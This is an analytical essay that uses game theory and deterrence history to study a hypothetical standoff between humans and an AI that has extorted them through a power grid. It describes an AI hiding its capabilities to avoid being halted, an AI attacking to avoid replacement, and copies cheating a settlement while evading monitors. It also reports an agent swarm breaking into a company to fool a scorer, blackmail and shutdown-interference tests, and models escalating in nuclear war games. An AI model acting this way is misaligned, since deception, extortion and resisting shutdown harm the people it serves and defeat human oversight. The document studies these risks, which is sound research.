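Some risk remains even if neither side would ever choose to attack, because events can get out of hand. In his 2003 article, Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. We can put this into a formula. If prevailing is worth V, backing down costs B and catastrophe costs K, the highest acceptable risk is

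R = (V + B)/(V + K).

Suppose the dispute is about computers, with V = 10, B = 20 and K = 100. Humans would accept a risk of up to 27% before backing down. If the dispute is about the off-switch and backing down costs 90 instead of 20, they would accept up to 91%.

Powell argues that crises happen when the two sides are unsure which of them is more resolute, because if they knew, the less resolute side would give way at the outset. The original extortion could mislead the AI about the humans' resolve, because it showed how they behave when asked to give up some computers. An AI that expected them to give up the off-switch just as readily would be badly wrong.

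The same formula shows another drawback of partial protection. If the backup generators reduce the harm of a catastrophe from 100 to 60, the highest risk that humans will accept in the dispute over computers rises from 27% to 43%. Powell similarly thinks that American missile defences, unless extremely effective, would probably increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the country would press its interests harder in a crisis.

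### How often do leaders strike out of fear?

People who fear an attack may not calculate this way. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argues that analysts give too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to leaders' state of mind. He imagined various ways a leader might come to order a nuclear first strike, and most involved desperation or fatalism. For example, a leader might decide that total war was inevitable or that the enemy was almost certain to attack. Davis expects people under such stress to focus on the worst case when they reject an option and on the best case when they are desperate for one to work.

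Davis also sees some grounds for optimism. Political leaders tend to ask for a range of advice, and they care a great deal about avoiding damage to their own country. He suggests constantly reminding them that even a first strike wouldn't save the country, so that going second doesn't seem so much worse. That was good advice for the superpowers because it was true that neither could save itself by striking first. Humans facing an AI that was still in a few buildings might be able to save themselves that way, so it would be hard to give them the same reminder honestly.

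The historical record suggests that fear of being attacked rarely starts a war by itself. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

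The count depends heavily on the requirement that a war be started mainly out of fear of attack. Germany in 1914 feared an early attack, but many of its leaders also worried that Russia would be too strong to fight in a few years, which would make the war at least partly preventive. A looser rule would include wars in which fear of attack was one motive among several.

It's also hard to turn three preemptive wars into a probability, because we would need to know how many times leaders seriously expected an attack and could have struck first. If there were 30 such occasions, they attacked 10% of the time, and if there were 300, 1%. Leaders who understand the danger may also avoid these crises or back down early, so the rarity of preemptive war doesn't show that a crisis is safe once it has begun.

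Some of the concerns that have kept states from striking first might not restrain an AI or the humans it has extorted. Reiter argues that attacking first is politically damaging. On the morning of 6 October 1973, for example, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but they decided not to strike first, partly because they didn't want to lose American support. An AI that had already extorted a government would have little goodwill left to lose. Humans who shut it down might be blamed for the blackout, but probably not for breaking their promise.

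## What happens as one side grows stronger?

In 1914, the fear that Russia would soon be too strong to fight gave Germans a reason for war, even those who expected no Russian attack that summer. The grid settlement could create a similar fear on either side, because the AI has new computers to put to use and the engineers are repairing the grid. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are and how strong they will become. The side that is about to grow stronger would like to keep the peace by making concessions, but it can offer only so much today, and it can't bind itself to keep making them once it is strong.

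### The price of waiting a year

Suppose humans and the AI are dividing something worth 1 each year, and an attack by either side would permanently destroy 20% of it. If humans attempt a shutdown today, they have a 70% chance of winning everything that is left. By next year the AI will have made full use of its computers, and the humans' chance will fall to 30% and stay there. Let d be the weight humans put on next year compared with this one, so that receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d).

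Striking today gives humans 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year on average, which is worth

0.56/(1 − d).

If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is everything, or 1. From next year, though, the AI could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by attacking, so it won't accept less than that. Humans can then expect at most the other 0.44, and waiting is worth no more than

1 + 0.44d/(1 − d).

Humans therefore do better by striking if d is above about 0.79. If d is 0.9, for example, striking is worth 5.6 and waiting at most 4.96.

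A human strike is a bad result for both sides. With d at 0.9, the whole stake is worth 10, and a strike leaves humans with 5.6 on average and the AI with 2.4. If the AI could bind itself to give humans 0.6 every year, humans would get 6 and the AI would get 4. But a year from now the AI could get 0.56 a year by force, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 0.4.

Whether humans strike depends largely on how far their chances of winning would fall if they waited. If their chances fell only to 50%, humans could still expect up to 0.6 a year after the shift. That is more than the 0.56 they would get by striking, so they would wait however much they cared about the future. Very patient humans would accept a fall of up to k/(1 − k) without striking, where k is the share of the stake that an attack destroys. This limit is 25 percentage points when k is 20%. When k is 50%, it is 100 points,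 so even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat wouldn't justify a strike.

Humans also have less reason to strike first if power shifts slowly. If the fall from 70% to 30% took four years instead of one, the AI could make large concessions in each of those years, and humans would strike only if d were above about 0.94. If it took twenty years, d would have to be above about 0.99. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power quickly: developers keep adding data and computing power, this sometimes produces new abilities suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly help to improve AI systems. He adds that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

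The concession itself can also shift the balance of power, as giving up the computers might here. Powell reports a surprising result of Fearon's that if each concession changes the balance only slightly, the stronger side can keep its demands just low enough that the weaker side never has a reason to fight. Humans who expect to give up one data centre after another therefore wouldn't necessarily do better to fight at the start. Fighting can result when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. In Powell's version, the jump has to be at least k/(1 − k), the same 25 points as above, to make fighting certain between very patient sides. For an AI, the equivalent might be the data centre that lets it run without human help, and nobody may know which one that is until the AI has it.

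Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise it, a side can either strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent. Suppose each side has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if the other does. Each can then get 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 a year by attacking first, and no division of the 1 available each year can give both sides that much. If the chances were 60% and 40%, each would need only 0.48, and a settlement would be possible.

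### When the AI is the one in decline

If we swap the two sides in the first example, an AI whose chance of a successful takeover is about to fall from 70% to 30% should attack under the same conditions. That chance might fall because engineers close its ways into the grid or its developers train a newer model to guard against it.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it may attack even if it is fairly weak. Suppose the settlement gives it 0.3 this year, after which its replacement will be ready and humans can easily switch it off. A takeover has a 30% chance of success today and would again destroy 20% of the stake, so an attempt is worth 0.24/(1 − d), where d is now the AI's patience. That is more than 0.3 if d is above 0.2. Even if humans gave the AI everything for a year, it would attack if d were above 0.76. It would probably lose, but it expects to end up with nothing anyway.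 Humans could promise to keep the old AI running, but they would have little reason to keep that promise once the AI could no longer hurt them.

The AI might mind less if the new model shared its goals, but developers who had just been extorted would presumably try to prevent that.

An AI that expects to grow stronger has an incentive to wait, but humans can't assume that it will. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states won't start wars, because they gain by waiting. But it counts Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war.

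Humans and the AI may well disagree about how their odds of winning are changing, and each could then conclude that this is its last good year to attack. Humans might focus on the AI's new computers while the AI focuses on the repairs to the grid. If they agreed about the odds, at most one of them could be in decline, because one side's chance of winning rises as the other's falls.

A government may also have a reason to strike before it loses office. Powell describes leaders who choose a war that is bad for their country because winning it would help them stay in power. Suppose the settlement gives humans 0.6 a year, but the government has only a 40% chance of re-election. If the government cares only about what it will control in office, the settlement is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to it. A shutdown is worth slightly less to the country, 0.56, but if winning would raise the chance of re-election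 to 90%, the shutdown is worth 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.50, to the government.

### Stopping the AI's growth

Humans might not have to attack the AI to stop it from growing stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this possibility. Humans and an AI bargain over how to divide resources in each of two periods. After the first, humans can halt the move to a more capable AI that needs them less, which keeps the first bargain in force. If they don't, the two sides bargain again. By then the AI may be more capable, less dependent on humans and better at bargaining, and humans may have more to lose from a dispute.

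Humans halt the AI if they expect the second bargain to give them less than the first. If they would halt it at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt it at any higher level, as long as the two sides could still reach an agreement.

A halt sometimes makes both sides worse off. It does if some later division would have left neither worse off than the old bargain and at least one better off. Humans would accept that division if they could count on getting it. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit itself in the first period, humans halt only when no such division exists. He suggests setting up any commitment device early, while humans can still halt the AI, because the terms of a later one would reflect the AI's greater strength.

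Partly aligning an AI doesn't necessarily make humans less likely to halt it. In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold between the periods, and he tries 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI cares nothing for humans, they halt it at a loss to both sides in 65% of the combinations. If its alignment is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives humans a better first bargain, which leaves them with more to protect. At 0.998, these halts disappear. The percentages depend on the values he chose, so they aren't estimates of how often humans would halt a real AI.

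In this model, humans who halt the AI lose only the gains from a better bargain later. That seems too optimistic for the grid settlement, because an AI that can black out the country might treat a freeze on its computers as a breach. Humans would then have to choose between striking and waiting again. The model also assumes that a halt works, but an AI that was secretly using other people's machines might go on growing.

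### Why a capable AI would hide its strength

Humans have to know how capable the AI is before they can decide whether to halt it. Mohseni argues that if humans have a policy of halting capable AIs, every capable AI has a reason to look weak, including one that wishes humans well.

In his model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or not, and the two traits are independent. Humans see the result of an evaluation and then halt the AI or let it continue. They would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, because the harm it might do if misaligned outweighs the good it might do if aligned. A capable AI can hide its ability, though doing so leaves it somewhat worse off, and the evaluation sometimes detects the deception.

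Suppose continuing is worth 10 to a capable AI, hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 2, and the evaluation catches 40% of AIs that hide. An honest AI gets 0 because humans halt it. One that hides has a 60% chance of getting 10, so its expected payoff is 6 − 2 = 4. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, since it also values the good it would do for humans. So humans can't treat hiding as evidence of bad intentions.

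Now suppose 20 out of 100 AIs are highly capable. The evaluation catches eight of them, and the other twelve pass along with the 80 weak ones. An AI that passes therefore still has a 13% chance of being highly capable, down from 20% before the evaluation. Mohseni says that evaluation "does not reveal capability" in this case, which is a little too strong, because it does identify eight of the highly capable AIs.

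Mohseni's result also requires humans to be willing to let an AI that passes continue. If they gain 1 from a weak AI and lose 3 on average from a capable one, they are willing only if no more than about 36% of AIs are highly capable.

The result also depends on what "aligned" means. Mohseni's aligned AI cares about how well humans do, but it will deceive them to avoid a halt. An AI that hated deceiving people would lose much more by hiding and might take the test honestly.

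After the extortion, humans would already know that the AI was misaligned and capable of getting into a power grid. They would mainly want to know how much it had grown since. In the example where humans' chances fall from 70% to 30%, suppose they suspect that the AI is concealing an advance that will cause the whole fall. Without the advance, their chances would stay at 70%. Very patient humans would strike if they thought the advance was more than 62.5% likely to exist. They might then attack an AI that hadn't grown at all but couldn't prove it.

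Better information wouldn't always prevent an attack, though. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to concede. An accurate evaluation could likewise make humans more willing to attack if it showed that the AI was growing stronger quickly and wanted everything.

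### Four precautions and what they threaten

Both sides would probably spend the first year of the settlement protecting themselves. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that whether a country can do this without making its neighbours less safe depends on two conditions. The first is whether defence has the advantage over attack, and the second is whether other countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

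Defence has the advantage when it is easier to hold territory than to take it. A country that fears invasion can then dig trenches, and its neighbours can dig their own without alarming anyone. In 1914 most European leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so they hurried to strike. They were wrong, because machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

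He separates two questions about this advantage. One is whether a country does better to attack or defend with the forces it already has, which affects the danger of war in a crisis. The other is how much a country must spend to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on attack, which affects arms races. If a rival spends $10 more and the country can restore its safety by spending $6, the rival may respond with $3.60, and the race soon dies down. If the country must spend $12 to offset $10, each response is larger than the last.

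The AI may have the easier task in the grid settlement. It can probably copy itself for much less than humans would spend finding the copy. It also needs only one way into the grid, while the engineers have to find every one.

However, a greater advantage for the attacker isn't always worse. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks without arming heavily. As the advantage moves towards attack, their welfare first falls and then rises. So if attack is very easy, making it a little harder could leave both sides worse off.

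Jervis thinks the security dilemma almost disappears when defensive and offensive preparations look different. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get some warning when another state starts to buy weapons it would need only for an attack. Under the settlement, most of the precautions look the same whether a side is preparing to defend itself or to attack.

| Precaution | What it protects | What else it makes easier |
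|---|---|---|
| Humans repair the grid | Homes, hospitals and factories | A shutdown without a blackout |
| Humans build a faster cutoff | Their ability to stop a takeover | A surprise shutdown |
| The AI spreads its copies | Its survival after a shutdown | A takeover from many places at once |
| The AI gets its own power and chips | Its survival if humans cut it off | A blackout that doesn't disable the AI |

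The AI would have reason to object to repairs to the grid, even though they look purely defensive and it could see that the engineers were only closing security holes, because those holes deter humans from shutting it down. Jervis explains that a second-strike capability on both sides can have the same effect as a strong defence. This works only while each side remains vulnerable, and every repair makes humans slightly less vulnerable.

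An AI that got its own power stations purely as insurance would still threaten humans, because it would no longer depend on them, and Mohseni counts that dependence as one of humans' two sources of leverage. Similarly, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, but Jervis notes that such a navy was bound to threaten any other country with valuable sea trade. If the AI could suddenly do without human electricity, the balance of power might also shift in one large jump, which is the most dangerous kind of shift in Powell's model.

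Agreements can sometimes make forces kept for defence less useful for attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defend its home waters but not go far beyond them, and an American fleet attacking Japan would have had to cross the ocean without fortified bases.

Making a surprise attack less disastrous for its victim can also help. Jervis points out that a state, unlike a person, is hard to kill, so it can often wait to see what a rival does. An AI confined to one data centre is more like a person. Humans might calm it by promising that if they ever shut it down, they would store a copy and run it again later. A stored copy couldn't attack anyone, so the promise would do little to help a takeover. But the AI would have to trust humans to keep the promise after they had won.

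### A war the United States chose not to start

After 1945 the United States also had a military advantage that it could expect to lose. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards. Some Americans wanted to use that lead. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. A few days later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after a newspaper quoted him as saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

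President Eisenhower wrote in a 1953 letter to Dulles, which Powell quotes, that the United States could deter a Soviet attack by staying permanently ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that if the cost continued indefinitely, it would drive the country to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war themselves at the best moment.

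Powell uses the letter to illustrate a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. If the two sides together spend more on guarding against each other than a war would destroy, and both are very patient, at least one of them would rather fight. In the grid example, an attack destroys 20% of the stake. If each side spent 11% of it every year on guards, repairs and hidden copies, the total would be 22%, so the settlement would fail.

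Eisenhower's fear about the cost didn't come true. According to Jervis, by 1978 the United States was spending less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Losing its lead also turned out to be tolerable. During the debate over the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme had warned that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents thought the United States could fall behind for a while and still be safe. The Soviet Union eventually caught up, but it couldn't use its new strength to attack the United States without being destroyed itself.

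American planners also doubted that a preventive war would work. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, rejected one partly because an atomic attack would probably leave the Soviet Union still fighting and able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. Eisenhower's statement of security policy in January 1955 also rejected preventive war.

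We can't tell from a single case how often leaders resist this temptation. Leaders may also see war differently if they think it is coming anyway. Bismarck once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but Jervis also quotes him as saying that no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment.

The arms race, too, may have come from incompatible aims rather than a misunderstanding. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's work, Gavin recalls his surprise at realising that Jervis had come to believe the security dilemma didn't cause the Cold War. If the superpowers' aims were incompatible, reassurance could have had only a limited effect, and the same may be true between humans and an AI that has already extorted them.

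If the AI were still in a few buildings, humans would have less reason to hold back than Truman and Eisenhower did. Few people would find switching off an extortionist's computers as repugnant as bombing Soviet cities. A quick shutdown might also destroy very little. If it destroyed 5% of the stake instead of 20%, very patient humans would strike to avoid a fall of only about five percentage points in their chance of winning. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, a single building it could reach in an afternoon, may be a closer comparison than the war the United States decided not to fight.

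## Do real AI systems and governments fit these models?

The models so far have one human player and one AI, and each works out what it would gain by attacking. They leave out outsiders like Israel, which could not be bound by anything Iraq agreed with France, the country that sold it the reactor. A real settlement would involve rival governments, the companies that own the data centres, and possibly thousands of copies of the AI. Some evidence from simulated crises and large groups of AI systems also suggests that they don't always calculate carefully.

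### Adding more players

The option to back down can keep two nuclear powers at peace even when striking first has an advantage. In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell (2009) finds that a crisis among M powers is completely stable, with no chance of general nuclear war, if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is higher than (M − 1)/M. This threshold is 50% for two powers, 67% for three and 80% for five.

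A simplified argument, which isn't Powell's own proof, shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose three powers are certain to end up at war. The one most likely to strike first must have at least a one-third chance of doing so, which leaves at most a two-thirds chance that another does. If it would strike only when that chance is above two thirds, it won't strike. But then it can't be the power most likely to strike first, so the war can't happen. With five powers, the two-thirds limit rises to four fifths.

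In an earlier example, the side that could back down would strike only if it put the chance of an attack above 80%. That threshold is high enough for complete stability with up to four powers, but not with five. A threshold of 62.5% is high enough with two powers but not with three. Powell's condition guarantees peace when it is met, but failing to meet it doesn't make war certain.

The number of powers in the grid settlement isn't obvious. Three governments that always act together would count as one, while copies of the AI that could attack on their own might count separately. Powell's model also lets every superpower strike every other, but a foreign government might want to attack only the AI.

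The AI could also trust each human party and still face too much risk from all of them combined. If twelve governments, agencies and companies could each start a shutdown, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any month, the AI faces a risk of about 1.2% a month, or 13% a year. In Saklakov's model, an AI that would lose fifty months' reward by taking over can tolerate only about 1.05% a month. Any election could also bring in a government that never made the promise.

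Division also weakens humans' bargaining position. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. A country that threatened to cut off the AI's chips would have little leverage if its neighbour were willing to sell them.

### Why another country might attack the AI

A foreign government might see the settlement itself as a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state has reason to fear a rival's powerful AI because the rival may use it to dominate other states, and if the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. They expect states to deter one another from building such AI by threatening to sabotage it, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

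"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities. The paper argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because data centres are so vulnerable to sabotage and cyberattacks.

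After the extortion, it would be too late for a foreign government to deter anyone from building the AI, but it might threaten the country that had just given the AI more computers and demand that the AI be shut down. This would pressure the host government to break its promise, even if that government had been willing to keep it.

The AI's threat to the grid would restrain a foreign government less than it restrained the host. In the earlier example, where a shutdown did humans 60 units of harm, they would attempt a shutdown out of fear only if they saw more than a 62.5% chance of an imminent takeover. If a shutdown would do a foreign country only 30 units of harm, mostly through the host's retaliation, and the other figures stayed the same, its threshold would be 25%. The AI might therefore depend on its host's armed forces for protection. It could also threaten foreign grids, but that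 would make more enemies.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the sabotage argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, an AI better than humans across all strategically important areas. The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all three are true is about 25%.

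One objection Delaney collects is that there is no clear moment when a growing AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. China might hesitate because it feared American retaliation or expected to catch up. Sabotage might also fail if the Americans moved the work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney replies to some of these points. For example, he notes that AI computing is currently concentrated in a few places, and that small attacks could show where a country draws the line before anyone used missiles.

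A known case of extortion would weaken the objection about timing, since a threat to black out a country is much easier to recognise than a gradual increase in computing power. But attacking another nuclear power's territory would still be almost as frightening, so Delaney's 25% can't be used to estimate the chance that an outsider would attack after a settlement. He also treats each country as a single actor, which he thinks fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI.

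Even a small covert attack could upset the settlement. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable enough to hide a good deal of sabotage. An AI whose chips started failing might not know whether the cause was ordinary faults, foreign interference, or the start of a shutdown by the people it had bargained with. If a foreign cyberattack on a power plant caused a blackout, humans might blame the AI.

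### Would every copy keep the promise?

The AI could have trouble binding its own side. Even identical copies may receive different information and instructions, and developers might modify some of them. Mohseni models a mixed population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share x, and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction s of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

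s × q < x.

The model is about AIs that care for humans, but it can also describe AIs that keep a bargain with them. Suppose copies that keep the settlement leave humans 20% of the resources they could take, and cheating copies leave nothing. If monitors catch half the cheats and take 30% of what they have, a cheat loses 15% on average, which is less than the 20% it gains, so cheating spreads. If monitors take 60% instead, the average loss rises to 30% and cheating dies out.

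Preventing cheating is harder if the monitors are copies of the AI, because Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't catch anyone. With the 60% penalty, cheating still dies out if fewer than a third of the copies cheat. Above a third, the honest monitors catch too few cheats, and cheats take over the population. He therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

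But copies may not compete for resources this way. If one central system decides which copies run, a copy that cheats and acquires more computing power won't necessarily multiply. The AI would then be closer to the single player in the other models, but the central system would be an obvious first target for a shutdown.

### Seven hundred agents and one target

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how extensively separate AI agents can act together. The agents broke in to look for information about how an automated test scored their work. The attack was not extortion, because they did not threaten Hugging Face or demand a concession.

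METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study the records. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks, some of them unintentionally impossible, and had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

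The agents behaved like one player in some respects. They divided up the work, developed commands such as "HOLD" and "VETO", and followed coordinators whom no one had appointed. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

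The agents weren't completely united, however. METR found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. A leading coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents also had an unusually good reason to cooperate, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. We can't tell from their cooperation whether they would have kept a promise that benefited outsiders at their own expense. Their instructions clearly limited them to one specified weakness per task, and they put enormous effort into getting around this rule.

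The agent that started the main message board later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time to run. The newer agent took over the research and soon had hundreds of other agents working on it. An AI could pass on the terms of a settlement in the same way, but its successor would need its own reason to honour them.

The attack also gives a rough idea of what a partial shutdown might achieve. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that agents had been using for an earlier message board, which erased all the messages. By 8 July, new agents had found ways to communicate again. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis rated as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but some agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. METR doesn't know why so many stopped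 together, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that this may have made the attackers seem more coordinated than they were. They also didn't investigate whether the attackers would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

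We know more about how AI systems act when researchers put them in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose their actual move. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

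At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Two of those resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move the models made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of their choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

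This weakens the argument that an option to back down keeps a crisis stable, because the option does nothing if neither side would use it. However, the games weren't much like a settlement. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat and couldn't lead to a lasting deal that suited both. The models also played the roles of human leaders, some described in their briefings as unpredictable, rather than AIs trying to protect themselves from shutdown.

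GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for eighteen turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of the rest of the scenarios. The grid settlement would also have a deadline, since the AI's threat would end when the engineers finished their repairs. Several quiet months before then might not be good evidence that the final week would be quiet too.

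The models also responded very differently to mutual fear. In a scenario about first strikes, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini started an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In the scenarios about a shift in power, the models always gave reasons for acting before their chance disappeared. But at least some of the instructions had told them that the opportunity might not come again, so this isn't evidence that they would have thought of preventive war themselves.

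Some of the models exploited accidents. When the rule escalated a player's move, only that player knew it was accidental. Gemini once reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained. A hotline might not help much after a false alarm if the side that caused it would rather keep the other side afraid.

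Copies of the same model didn't necessarily cooperate when Payne gave them opposing countries. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signals. At Hugging Face, copies of one model worked together because they had the same problem to solve. An AI's copies might be just as united after a settlement if the same shutdown threatened them all, but much less united if humans offered to keep some of them running.

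Payne cites two 2024 studies that also found aggressive tendencies. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. None of these studies shows what a more capable AI would do if its own survival were at stake.

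### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Other experiments have resembled the original extortion more closely. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several developers. Each model managed the email of a fictional company and learned both that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models don't do this in the same test.

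The same year, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7.

A common objection is that these scenarios are too contrived to show much about AI systems in ordinary use. Anthropic's test gave the model a secret it could use for blackmail, threatened it with replacement, and left it few other ways to protect itself. These conditions rarely occur together in real offices, and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such blackmail in real use. We therefore can't use the test's blackmail rates to estimate how often a deployed AI would blackmail anyone.

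The newer Claude models' better results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that recognises a famous test might behave better in it than elsewhere. Alternatively, developers may have trained the newer models not to blackmail.

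The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to dismiss artificial tests altogether, because those agents were also working on artificial tasks when they broke into a real company. But the agents ignored limits to finish a task, which doesn't show that AI systems would blackmail people to avoid replacement.

The main problem with using the blackmail tests to study settlements is that they end too early. They measure whether a model makes a threat, but not what it does after the executive gives in. Researchers could continue the scenario by having him cancel the replacement while the model still knew about the affair. They could then see whether the model left him alone, asked for something else, or exposed him when it found a new plan to replace it.

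## Can inspection and disarmament remove the reason to strike first?

An executive who cancels a plan to replace an AI can revive the plan the next day, and the AI still knows about his affair. Each side would presumably like the other to give something up. Schelling argues, less obviously, that a side can gain by giving up some of its own ability to attack, or by paying to improve its opponent's warning system.

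He makes it in a footnote to his model of surprise attack. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5, and an attack that fails to surprise the other side is worth 0. If humans have an 80% chance of surprising the AI, attacking is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to them, so they attack. The AI can work this out and attacks at the same moment, which leaves both with 0. If humans instead reduce their chance of surprise to 50%, and the AI's chance is also 50%, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.75, so both sides keep the peace and get 1.

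Humans gain by weakening themselves only if the AI can see it. Giving the AI a better alarm would have the same effect, because it would also make the AI harder to surprise. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, since otherwise they can't do business. In the grid settlement, humans might give the AI a live feed from the cameras and power meters at its data centres, so it could tell a local fault from the start of a shutdown.

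### Which weapons should go first?

Schelling distinguishes weapons that are useful mainly for striking first from weapons that are just as useful for striking back. An exposed missile aimed at enemy missiles is useful mainly for striking first, because it may not survive an attack and has few targets left once the enemy has fired. A missile on a hidden submarine that can hit only cities is just as useful after an attack, so it gives neither side a reason to strike first. Schelling therefore thinks that measures against surprise attack should protect the most horrifying weapons, and he likens the result to an old-fashioned exchange of hostages.

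By this reasoning, disarmament should start with the AI's power to disable human controls and the humans' power to cut off the AI without warning. These abilities are more dangerous than the AI's access to the grid because each works best against an opponent that hasn't yet acted. Humans would probably want the AI to give up its grid access first, but a blackout is mainly a way of hurting people after a shutdown.

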